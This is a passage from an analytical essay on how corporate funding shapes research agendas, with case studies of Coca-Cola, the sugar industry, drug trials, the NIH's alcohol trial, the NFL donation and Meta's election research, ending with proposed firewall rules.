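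Many cases of distraction are also cases of selection, because the company picks scientists who already study the convenient cause. Companies with opposing interests may partly offset each other's influence. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease.

### Selection by access to data

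Technology companies can select researchers by giving them data as well as money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways companies influence research on their own products, including burying internal findings, publishing only welcome ones and denying outsiders data. Those methods require someone to withhold findings or data, whereas selective funding can bias a field even if no one interferes with the researchers' work.

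Their example of selective access is a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Its two academic leaders already had ties to the company. They could choose their team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Such access probably works much like the sponsor's money in Holman and Bruner's model, since large datasets help researchers publish in leading journals and advance faster. Some of these researchers later become editors and reviewers, and can favour their own methods in other people's work without any misconduct.

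Bak-Coleman and colleagues also show that a finding can depend on an ordinary statistical choice. One study with Meta found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The result was statistically significant before a correction for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.015) but not after it (*p* = 0.076). Meta's internal research on the platform's benefits for well-being had used a threshold of 0.1, which the corrected result would have met. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and some researchers are stricter than others. A company that chose lenient researchers to study benefits and strict ones to study harms could get favourable findings even if they all followed accepted practice.

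### What each safeguard would change

A publication contract would not change the outcome in Holman and Bruner's model, because it protects the scientist's method and right to publish, and the model already assumes that both are secure.

A firewall can remove the sponsor's threshold if an intermediary chooses grantees without regard to the sponsor's preferences. But an intermediary that rewards past output will keep favouring people the sponsor chose earlier. O'Connor and Freeborn would go further and have a publicly controlled body pool companies' money and distribute it, partly by lottery if necessary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want an absolute firewall in technology research, because academics would lose data they cannot get elsewhere.

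Disclosure affects neither the threshold nor the extra productivity, but it could help an independent funder counteract the sponsor. In Holman and Bruner's model, an agency did this by ignoring sponsored work when it judged scientists' output. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto ask how a real agency would know which work to ignore. Meta's research site names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Even complete disclosure would miss part of the effect, since a student who trained in a sponsored laboratory but never took company money would have nothing to declare.

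Contracts, firewalls and disclosure do little about selective sharing, because the studies are public, their authors may have no ties to the company, and the contracts behind them may be perfect.

### From a possible mechanism to a common one

These results depend on assumptions that favour the sponsor. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation, scientists never change their method, whatever they learn, whereas real heart researchers could change theirs after the trial that counted deaths. Only funded scientists produce evidence in the simulation, so a sponsor with no competitors controls everything the community learns. Weatherall and colleagues let policymakers count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist's effect but did not eliminate it.

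Nobody fitted the main numbers in these models to a real field. Weatherall and colleagues chose theirs partly to keep the computing time manageable, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto chose theirs so that the simulation would settle in a reasonable number of rounds. The 1.5 successors in the heart example are also invented. With 1.1 successors instead, the death counters would still hold 43 per cent of posts after three generations, a drop many people would hardly notice.

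The models show that money can bias a field without corrupting or frightening anyone in it, but not how often this happens. Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model shows more than a possibility, because historians have documented that the tobacco industry used very similar methods. This evidence supports their account of tobacco, but any other field would need its own.

Such evidence is hard to interpret even where the funding is known. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, added up the years in which each of 1,210 authors had received funding from a technology company or collaborated with one. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Companies may have picked people whose approach suited them, as Holman and Bruner's sponsor does, or they may have sought out scientists who were already prominent,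 or changed the priorities of those they paid. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to record researchers' methods and topics before the first grant, then follow their careers and their students' careers alongside those of similar researchers without company funding.

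## Does industry money change what medicine and nutrition study?

Most research on whether companies influence the choice of research topics compares studies they fund with studies funded by others. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney searched for all research on this question up to September 2017, including interviews, surveys and analyses of companies' internal documents. They found 36 studies, covering tobacco, drug, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies, according to the university's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

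Nineteen of the 36 studies compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that can be sold. Seven used internal documents to show how companies had tried to reshape whole fields by promoting topics that helped their legal and political positions. The other ten asked researchers about their own experience. Fabbri said in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* that industry money tended to accompany a shift towards applied research with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should help set research agendas, and those who accepted industry money were more likely to be in favour.

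Companies predictably pay for research on things they can sell, and the nineteen comparisons do not show what the same scientists would have studied without the money. The documents show companies' intentions, but only for companies whose papers became public, often because someone was already suspicious of them. Interviews depend on researchers knowing why they chose their topics. Because these weaknesses differ, the agreement among the three kinds of study is some evidence of an effect, but none of them measures how large it is.

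### Three studies of nutrition research

Fabbri's group also did three studies of its own. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017), Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues classified 213 trials of diets meant to prevent or reduce obesity. They expected food companies to prefer trials of single nutrients, because a company can add fibre to a breakfast cereal and advertise it but can't easily sell a Mediterranean diet. They also expected companies to avoid research on highly processed foods and on eating habits such as portion size.

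Two thirds of the industry-funded trials concentrated on specific nutrients, but the overall difference from other trials was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.083). Nor was the difference for highly processed foods, which 25 per cent of industry-funded trials mentioned, against 31.5 per cent of the others. The difference was significant for eating habits, which about a third of the industry-funded trials dealt with, compared with two thirds of the rest (*p* = 0.002). The group later summarised these results as no significant differences in topics, which overlooks the difference in eating habits.

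The group then examined 121 cohort studies, which follow people over several years without assigning them a diet. Industry-linked studies again looked at nutrients more often than foods, while about half of the others looked at foods and a fifth at whole diets. This difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.050). The earlier difference in eating habits had disappeared (*p* = 0.862).

For the third study, the researchers started from lists of research projects that Coca-Cola and Mars had funded, and looked for the resulting papers.

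| Sample | Industry-linked studies | Comparison group | Main findings on topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of diet and obesity, 1978–2013 | 24 | 127 | Less industry research on eating habits; no other significant difference |
| Cohort studies of diet and obesity, 2010–2016 | 16 | 96 | No clear difference |
| Papers from Coca-Cola and Mars projects | 204 | None | 40.7% on physical activity, 10.8% on highly processed foods |

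The samples of trials and cohort studies were too small to rule out a substantial effect. For highly processed foods in the trials, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 26 percentage points less coverage by industry to 13 points more, so companies might have avoided the subject a good deal or slightly favoured it.

Poor disclosure could also hide an effect. Thirty-seven of the 213 trials named no funder, so the researchers had to leave them out of the comparison. Papers that named a public grant but omitted a company's contribution would have distorted the results more, because they would have been counted as independent. Suppose 40 per cent of 100 independent studies examine sugary drinks, but only 10 per cent of 50 company-funded studies do. If half of the company-funded studies are counted as independent because their funding is undisclosed, the independent group's figure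 falls to 34 per cent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, and only 25 studies remain in the company group, which makes the gap harder to detect. Disclosure was better in the cohort studies, 95 per cent of which stated how they were funded, although some may still have left out a sponsor.

A more basic problem is that both samples contained only research on diet. A soft-drink company that wanted to turn attention from sugar to exercise would pay for research on exercise, which neither sample could include. The group pointed this out after the cohort study, and it was one reason to start from the companies' projects instead.

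That approach found a great deal of research on exercise, but with no comparison group of other funders' papers on nutrition and obesity, nobody can say whether 40.7 per cent is high. Almost half of the cohort studies considered highly processed foods, but they were all about diet, so comparing them with the companies' 10.8 per cent would exaggerate the companies' neglect of the subject. According to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*, Fabbri's group concluded that the companies' research appeared "to skew the evidence towards solutions favoring industry interests". The figures fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a general rise in interest in exercise.

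### What Coca-Cola wanted from its money

Coca-Cola's own documents provide some evidence of its intent. In July 2014 Rhona Applebaum, its chief health and science officer, emailed a small group of academics a proposal for a Global Energy Balance Network. "Energy balance" means matching the calories people consume to those they burn, which a person can in principle do by exercising more while drinking as much soda as before. The company spent $1.5 million on the network, according to *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018).

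Coca-Cola intended the network to "change the conversation" about obesity and to serve as a weapon in a "growing war" between public health experts and industry, but the network would present itself as an "honest broker". The company planned to train journalists, meet policymakers and get the network's scholars onto government panels. It also wanted the network to connect funders with "the most influential researchers using an energy balance approach". That March, Applebaum had told two of the academics that the company needed to be "hands-off" once the network got going.

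The proposal is unusually direct evidence that a company wanted to influence which cause of obesity people studied and talked about, but it doesn't show that the plan worked. Barlow and colleagues included the co-director of the campaign group that obtained the proposal, but the passages they quote are damaging even without their interpretation.

Coca-Cola could also influence what scientists discussed without telling anyone what to say. It gave $100,000 to a 2012 conference on physical activity and public health. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* reports an email in which Applebaum told a group of scientists that the sponsorship had earned the company two panels, and that its only part in planning them was "suggesting a topic area". The panels were on sedentary behaviour and the future of physical activity policy and research. She evidently saw this as a minor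 exception to the company's independence from the panels, but a company that wanted people to talk about exercise rather than sugar needed to do little more than suggest the topic.

Gregory Hand and Steven Blair, two of the network's leaders, had earlier written a paper with Edward Archer questioning the calorie figures in the main US diet survey. The three stated in a competing-interests notice, *Correction* (Archer, Hand and Blair, 2013), that an unrestricted Coca-Cola grant had paid for the work and that the company had no role in its design, analysis or writing. If this was accurate, the usual safeguards had worked. The accuracy of diet surveys is a good subject for research, but it was also a convenient one for a company whose critics relied on evidence about what people ate and drank.

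In 2015, after the *New York Times* reported on the network, Coca-Cola began publishing lists of the experts and projects it supported. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, compared the lists with acknowledgements in scientific papers. They found 331 papers, with 907 authors, that met the company's stated criteria. The lists named 218 people, including only 42 of those authors, but the company had no obvious reason to name every co-author of a paper. A fairer measure is that 152 of the 331 papers had no listed author, so the Coca-Cola part of Fabbri's third study may have missed much of the company's research.

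Serôdio and colleagues also used software to sort the abstracts of 389 papers by topic. They described the research as mostly about nutrition, with an emphasis on physical activity and energy balance, but concluded that most of Coca-Cola's support went to physical activity. The first description is probably safer. Their sample had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the company's money changed what anyone studied.

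### Sugar, tooth decay and heart disease

The sugar industry's documents about tooth decay provide stronger evidence of an effect on research topics. They show that the industry sent its ideas for protecting teeth to the National Institute of Dental Research, a public agency. Cristin Kearns and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, found that 78 per cent of this submission went into the agency's first call for proposals under a new tooth decay programme in 1971. Research that might have harmed sugar sales was missing from the programme's initial priorities.

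This comes close to observing a non-decision, because historians can compare the industry's submission with the agency's call for research. The comparison does not prove that the agency would otherwise have invited research on eating less sugar. Its scientists may already have thought that people would not give up sweets, in which case the industry was supplying arguments for a decision they were likely to make anyway. Even so, the industry got much of what it wanted into a public call, and scientists needed no connection with a sugar company to answer it.

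The heart disease documents are more ambiguous. In the 1960s the sugar industry paid Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Their review played down the evidence against sugar and emphasised the role of fat. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967 with no mention of the industry's money. Some nutrition researchers have since written that the industry shaped decades of research on diet and heart disease.

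The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed this reading in 2018, arguing that the Harvard scientists had not changed their views for money, that industry sponsorship was ordinary at the time, and that journals did not yet expect authors to disclose it. Many scientists with no link to the sugar industry also suspected fat, and egg and dairy producers were paying for rival research on sugar.

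These objections weaken the claim that the industry diverted a whole field, though they do not make its conduct look good. If the Harvard scientists already favoured the fat hypothesis, the industry may have chosen them for that reason and helped them reach more readers. A literature review is also a poor test of agenda-setting, because it answers an existing question. To show that the industry changed the agenda, a historian would need to find studies of sugar and heart disease that scientists were ready to do and then abandoned, or funding programmes that dropped the subject.

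### Which drug trials companies pay for

A drug trial's comparison group determines what the trial can show. Suppose a new blood-pressure drug and an older one each work in 60 per cent of patients, and a placebo works in 30 per cent. The new drug's maker can test it against the placebo and get an impressive, true result, but a trial against the older drug would show no advantage. Doctors choosing between the two drugs need the trial that compares them.

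Companies seem to prefer trials that help them. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. They conclude that companies avoid testing their drugs against competing treatments that might be just as good or better. This could explain part of the funding effect, because even studies with sound methods would favour the sponsor if it had picked a comparison its drug was likely to win.

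Some of these choices have good reasons. Regulators often want to know whether a drug works at all, and a placebo gives the clearest answer. A company also has to find the right dose. But someone still needs to compare competing drugs, and researchers can do this when a public body pays, as they did in trials that Italy's medicines agency funded with its levy on drug promotion. Companies' commercial interests probably explain the neglect of such comparisons better than scientific difficulty does.

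*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies showing that companies are also more likely to sponsor research on diseases that affect rich countries. One would expect this of firms that have to recover the cost of developing a drug.

Bero told the National Academies workshop that researchers cannot compare studies of a drug by sponsor when its manufacturer has paid for all of them, as is the case for some drugs. She added that such comparisons can show that funding bias exists but do not explain how it arises.

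### Do sponsors move researchers or find them?

A company that wants more research on exercise can pay sugar researchers to switch to exercise, or it can pay people who already study exercise. Both would produce the same number of sponsored papers, but the money would have changed what researchers chose to study only in the first case.

Blandinières and Pellens (2021), in *Scientist's industry engagement and the research agenda*, found that German scientists who worked more with industry were more likely to consider commercial factors when they chose a topic. Surveys can't easily show whether working with companies taught them to think that way or whether scientists who already did were more willing to work with companies.

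The best estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's topic comes from a study of public funding. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the NIH called for proposals on particular subjects and set money aside for them. Scientists could answer these calls or propose their own topics in the NIH's open competitions. Myers used software to measure how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, then estimated how much more money it took to attract scientists whose work was less similar.

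Moving a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a working paper by Myers that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers's appendix illustrates how small that shift is with the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the scientists would need to expect four times as much grant money for the second project to find it as attractive as the first.

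Money affected whether scientists applied for a grant, but its topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered much more. Being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Established scientists have equipment, skills and colleagues suited to their current subject, and a new grant does not replace all of these at once.

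If these figures apply even roughly to nutrition, Coca-Cola could not have redirected many sugar researchers with $1.5 million. At $1 million a year, that sum would have shifted one scientist's work only slightly for 18 months. It was much cheaper to give more money and a larger audience to people like Blair, who was already well known for his work on exercise. The company's plan to support influential researchers who already used an energy balance approach suggests that it understood this.

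Myers's estimate may overstate how much money it takes to change what researchers study. His scientists could turn to the NIH's open competitions if they disliked a targeted call, whereas a nutritionist whose only likely funder is a food company might change topic for much less. NIH staff also told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's research, so scientists may have already found those topics unattractive. And his estimate covers only researchers who had already published. A new doctoral student has little to give up and may take whatever subject the supervisor has money for.

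Larger grants may not push established researchers towards new subjects either. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) surveyed academics about how they would use hypothetical grants. With larger sums, they would expand ongoing projects more and pursue new directions less. A company that gives a big grant to someone already studying exercise should therefore expect more research on exercise, even without attaching conditions.

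Public funders have had similar difficulty redirecting research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the resulting papers. The funders' strategies had clearly changed the projects but had changed the papers less. Researchers may describe their plans in the funder's language and then do work fairly close to what they would have done anyway. If companies' grantees do the same, a list of funded projects will overstate how much the money changed their work.

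Selection is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the pattern among established scientists, but the money can still do harm. *Diversion Research* (Bramoulle, Figuieres and Preti, 2025) reports that tobacco companies spent $355 million on more than 1,900 research projects between 1954 and 1998, on topics such as heredity and nutrition in cancer. Funding on that scale can enlarge one part of a field even if no senior scientist changes subject, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

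### Evidence against a skew

Gulbrandsen and Smeby reported in 2005 that industry-funded academics published more and that the money let them study more novel and interesting topics, according to *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023). This suggests that company money pays for more than dull product testing. But a new and interesting topic can also be convenient for the sponsor, so the finding does not settle whether inconvenient topics get less attention.

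*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* criticises earlier studies, whether or not they found a significant skew, for looking only at direct links between universities and companies. A university that works closely with a drug company may pass the company's priorities on to universities that never deal with the company. The paper looked for this indirect influence in 95,415 articles published in 30 leading biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018. Large drug companies such as Roche, Merck and Novartis were among the 200 most prominent institutions in the network of co-authors. About 40 per cent of the most frequent technical phrases came from molecular biology, and only 1 per cent concerned the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics.

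The paper concludes that drug companies help to set the agenda. They may, but the evidence shows only that they were prominent in a literature dominated by molecular biology. Public agencies had their own scientific reasons to fund molecular biology, and leading journals may have preferred it. Estimating how much of the pattern the companies caused would require a comparison with a similar field that had no drug companies.

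Sponsored research can also be heavily skewed while the field as a whole changes little. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis of leading nutrition journals in which 13.4 per cent of articles from 2018 reported food-industry involvement. Suppose that two thirds of independent studies deal with eating habits but only one third of industry's do, as in Fabbri's trials. With industry involved in 13.4 per cent of studies, about 62 per cent of all studies would deal with eating habits instead of 67, a difference few readers would notice. The difference could be much larger in a narrow subject where companies pay for most of the work. The calculation also leaves out undisclosed sponsorship and any influence on researchers who take no company money.

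### What a decisive study would need

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* reports that there is little causal evidence that even government funding affects the direction of research, and that most of this evidence concerns health. A convincing study of company funding would need complete records of payments and applications, because acknowledgements and company lists are both incomplete. It would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. If the winners later moved towards the sponsor's preferred topics and the losers did not, the money would be the most likely reason.

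People who did not know who had funded each paper would then classify its topic, using categories fixed beforehand. The categories would have to include exercise as well as diet, or the study would have the same gap as Fabbri's samples. Researchers would need about 150 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 25 per cent in the share on highly processed foods, far more than the 24 industry-funded papers in the trials analysis. They would also have to follow the applicants' students, because a grant may affect what a student learns more than what the supervisor studies.

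Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would still miss scientists who saw the call and never applied. A funder could test for this by randomly assigning half of a group of universities to receive a call limited to exercise and the other half to receive an open call on obesity with the same budget. If only universities that received the open call proposed trials of giving up sugary drinks, the wording of the call would explain the difference. Few soft-drink companies would run this experiment, but a public agency could, and it would learn how far any funder's choice of subject affects what scientists propose.

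## What happened when firewalls were tested

In June 2018 the NIH ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking that had enrolled 105 of a planned 7,800 people. Five alcohol companies were paying about two thirds of the cost through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a private body that raises money for the agency's research. This arrangement should have kept the companies out of the science, but they had been discussing the trial with officials and scientists for months before the foundation became involved.

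### The alcohol trial

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial addressed a real dispute over whether a little alcohol protects the heart. Older studies that compared drinkers with abstainers suggested that it does. According to *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020), more rigorous studies, including some that stopped counting former drinkers as abstainers, found less benefit or none. The trial would assign people at random to have one drink a day or none, then compare how many developed heart disease or diabetes.

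Mitchell and colleagues analysed the emails that the NIH's investigators published. Two university researchers approached Diageo, a large spirits producer, in 2013. Diageo brought in two trade associations, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry body, later collected questions from other producers. The companies asked about almost every part of the design, including the sample size, whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, and how the researchers would announce bad results. Officials at the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the part of the NIH responsible for the trial, took part in these discussions and acknowledged that the study was very unlikely to go ahead without the industry's money.

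The scientists told alcohol executives in 2014 that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe", according to Begley and Joseph (2018) in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*. On a call that December, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish unwelcome results. Kenneth Mukamal, a Boston physician who became the lead investigator, said they would, but added that they were not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer. Someone from the industry also asked whether another health agency might "pick up the idea" and "go a different way with it". Mukamal replied that other groups had approached the researchers, some wanting to study alcohol and breast cancer. Rabin took these exchanges from the investigators' report in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased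 Study of Drinking*. The industry was evidently thinking about what the trial would study as well as what it would find.

The investigators concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". Its main outcome left out heart failure, and it was too small and too short to provide much evidence about cancer. Suppose half of the 7,800 participants had been women, and 2 per cent of the women who abstained had developed breast cancer during the trial, or 39 women. If a daily drink raised the risk by a tenth, there would have been about 43 cases among the drinkers, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of four.

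### Which rules the trial broke

Some NIH staff had asked companies for donations, which NIH staff may not do. They had also let two or three scientists who later led the trial influence the call for proposals as it was being written. According to the agency's response to the investigation, NIH (2018), the institute did not present the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, so other applicants had less chance to prepare.

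Some officials hid what they were doing. One senior staff member learned from a wine industry blog that a search for industry money was under way, and asked colleagues, "Anything seem broken here?" The institute's leaders agreed not to respond yet. MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies* quotes the investigators' finding that these officials appeared to have kept the talks from the foundation itself. The foundation could not shield the study's design from donors who had already discussed it.

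Disclosure failed too. The foundation's website named the five companies, but the public trial registry listed only NIAAA as the sponsor. The published scientific case for the trial did not mention the talks with industry.

Much else about the trial broke no rule. The NIH found no fault with the foundation's agreement. Companies could lawfully pay for a single project they liked, and nobody had to offer them one on alcohol and cancer. The scientists had told the grant reviewers in 2016 that the study was too small to identify harms. Even if officials had never spoken to the industry, the foundation could have shown the same design to the same five companies, which would have had the same reasons to fund it and could have turned down a larger trial able to detect breast cancer.

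It is hard to know how much the companies changed the design. Mitchell and colleagues argue that officials, researchers and executives produced the bias together, because asking a company for money means persuading it that the study serves its interests. But officials and researchers already shared the industry's view of what the trial would find, so the companies may have needed to do little more than recognise a promising project, much as the sponsor does in Holman and Bruner's model. Mukamal and his colleagues said they stood "fully and forcefully" behind the trial's scientific integrity, although Mukamal had earlier told the *New York Times* that he had had "literally no contact" with the industry.

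The breach became public because the *New York Times* obtained emails and travel vouchers under freedom-of-information law. Undark's *A Major Industry-Funded Alcohol Study Was Compromised* argues that such conflicts are probably not rare and that these researchers "just happened to get caught". One scandal is not enough to establish how common such conflicts are, but this trial did get through the NIH's own checks.

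The NIH responded with rules for the early stages. Institutes should clear calls for proposals in open session, outside scientists should not help write them, and staff must report their contacts with possible donors when they ask the foundation to start a partnership. The head of an institute must also certify that a project is one of the institute's priorities. These changes would have made the alcohol trial much harder to arrange, but they do not require an institute to establish whether it would have given the topic the same priority without the donor's money.

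Agenda-setting may also have gone beyond this one trial. The investigators noticed that NIAAA had reduced its funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy, but thought it normal for an institute's portfolio to change. Mitchell and colleagues want the reductions re-examined. In one of the emails, an NIAAA staff member reported that an executive of a spirits trade association "hit on me again" about a grant to study how privatisation affects drinking. Nobody has shown that such complaints led the institute to fund less of this work, but an official who receives several of them may hesitate over the next grant of that kind.

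The European Research Council, a public funder, has since backed a closely related trial in Spain. More than 10,000 regular drinkers will either stop drinking or drink moderately for four years, according to *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*. *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease* reports that the trial had recruited more than 7,500 people by November 2025. Studying the question therefore did not depend on industry money everywhere, even if American officials were right that their own budget could not cover such a trial.

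### The football league's gift

The National Football League gave money through the same foundation, and the dispute in that case began after the NIH had chosen a study. The league announced a $30 million donation for brain research in 2012, soon after the suicide of the linebacker Junior Seau. In December 2015, ESPN reported that the league had backed out of funding a league critic's seven-year, $16 million study of football and brain trauma at Boston University.

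An NFL spokesman told Fortune (2015) that the NIH made all the funding decisions and that the league had no "veto power" over its unrestricted grant, but ESPN reported that the league did have a veto and had used it. Democratic staff on a House committee described the contacts between the league, the foundation and the NIH in a May 2016 report, and in September the committee's Republican leaders asked for an inspector general's investigation into how the NIH had handled its funding decisions, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *500+ Pages of Documents on NFL Attempts to Influence NIH Funding*.

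The study went ahead despite the dispute over the veto, and the NIH paid for all of it. The firewall therefore protected the choice of researcher, which it had failed to do in the alcohol trial. But the NIH had to find $16 million that it could have spent on other research, and a smaller funder might have had to drop the study.

The NIH let the agreement expire in August 2017 with about $16 million unspent, WGBH (2017) reported. The NFL was then free to decide which questions the remaining money would support. It gave $7.65 million to a Defense Department programme on concussion in college athletes and military cadets, and the same amount to a study of head-injury patients at 18 sites. Another $2.25 million, including some new money, went to the National Institute on Aging for research on dementia. These were respectable projects that already had federal support, and the league had consulted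 experts about them.

The Daily Beast quoted a proposal to avoid such disputes by having the league simply donate money to the NIH, on terms that gave the agency "broad latitude" in choosing projects. The league would then have had no veto over a particular study, but it could still have seen who got the money before deciding how much to give next time.

### Grants without interference

Alcohol companies have also funded research through bodies that mostly left scientists alone. The seven researchers in Mitchell and McCambridge's "snowball" study, who had taken industry money early in their careers, all said it came without strings. Doctoral supervisors had introduced several of them to an industry funder. The grants were small and covered only direct costs, but they paid for conference travel and for ideas too undeveloped for a research council. One researcher said that without an early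 grant, "my career would have looked very different".

Some of the researchers later joined the committees that decided which proposals an industry-funded body would support. They said that peer review was independent and that they had refused the rare attempts to interfere. If their accounts are accurate, the firewall also held at the selection stage. But former grantees were now helping to choose new ones, and some invited colleagues to review applications. Because these former grantees had done well under the funder's priorities, they had little reason to notice what those priorities left out.

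One researcher already sat on the scientific committee of an industry body set up to address the social effects of drinking when they took an idea to it and wrote a proposal. The researcher said that "if they were interested they funded [the study]". Nobody interfered with the study, but the body could decide whether the study went ahead. David Jernigan, an alcohol policy researcher, told Public Health Post that the industry used its main American research foundation to "shape what questions researchers ask", which he considered perhaps one of its most important ways to interfere with research.

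The interviews are too few to confirm that, and they took place after the researchers' colleagues had become more critical of industry money. McCambridge had taken a public position on such funding, though Mitchell did the interviews. All seven researchers also won grants from governments or charities, so the industry was never their only possible source of support.

Some evidence also suggests that the industry's money did not change many findings. A preliminary study cited by Mitchell and McCambridge found no sign of a funding effect in research on alcohol and cardiovascular disease, except for stroke. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) found 161 publications from 1980 to 2016 that discussed the industry's part in research, but most expressed concerns or objections and only a few were studies.

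Philip Morris used outside peer reviewers for the external research programme it launched in 2000. Peer review can stop a company from rewarding poor science or punishing a good applicant it dislikes, but reviewers see only the proposals submitted in response to a call, as at the AI Safety Fund.

### Meta's election studies

Meta's studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had stronger protections than most company-funded research. Meta paid for the project, but the outside academics took no money from the company. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led the academic team with Talia Stroud, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". The academics had the final say over design, analysis and interpretation, and they hired their own press team. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About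 Social Media* (2023) that they had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

The project also had an independent observer, or rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In a 2023 *Science* article, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

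The academics controlled the design only within limits. They could study what happened when people left Facebook or saw posts in chronological order, but Meta did not let them invent new features and test whether these would reduce polarisation. Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics never held the raw data, so they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

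Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first among the 17 planned papers. They had told Wagner that the experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects. When the first four papers appeared, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner also saw an innocent reason for Meta's recommendation, since experiments are easier to analyse and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to the order, though they could have started with a broad study of political information on Facebook, which would have taken much longer.

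In another incident, Meta told one team that it could not have data on whom individual users follow. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team was already working with. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

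Several of the academics were more positive. They and Wagner told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's criticism, because outsiders can request only the data they know about and have little reason to propose experiments the company has ruled out. People involved in the project told Times Higher Education that it had shown the value of access to a platform's data, but warned against basing future collaborations on the same model.

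The academics did resist the company over publicity. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, one of its senior executives, before the papers came out, but delayed it after Tucker and Stroud objected strongly. The academics could control their own conclusions but not how Meta described them, and Clegg then presented the findings as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of his claims went beyond the papers, and *Science* also objected.

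Researchers can sometimes run experiments without a platform's permission. In 2025 Tucker and Jenny Allen wrote a commentary on an experiment that reordered partisan posts in people's feeds without the platform's cooperation, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Meta had not let its academic partners design changes of this kind. Outside researchers cannot use all of a company's data on its users, but the company has no say over the research question.

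### What a firewall on topics would have to cover

A firewall that begins when the foundation receives a cheque is too late to protect the choice of topic. Suppose the five alcohol companies had offered $67 million for research on moderate drinking under stricter terms:

1. The companies pay the full sum before anyone drafts a call, and they cannot withdraw it.
2. Scientists with no ties to the industry choose the questions in public, and publish those they considered and rejected.
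3. Anyone can apply, and no donor or official discusses the call privately with a likely applicant.
4. A panel selects the studies, and past industry grantees do not control it.
5. The companies agree in advance how they will decide on further funding, so that they cannot use the next payment to punish an unwelcome topic.

The panel could then have funded a trial large enough to study breast cancer, or several studies of alcohol taxes. When researchers need a company's data as well as its money, as they did with Meta, the agreement would also have to let them see what data exist and require the company to explain each refusal.

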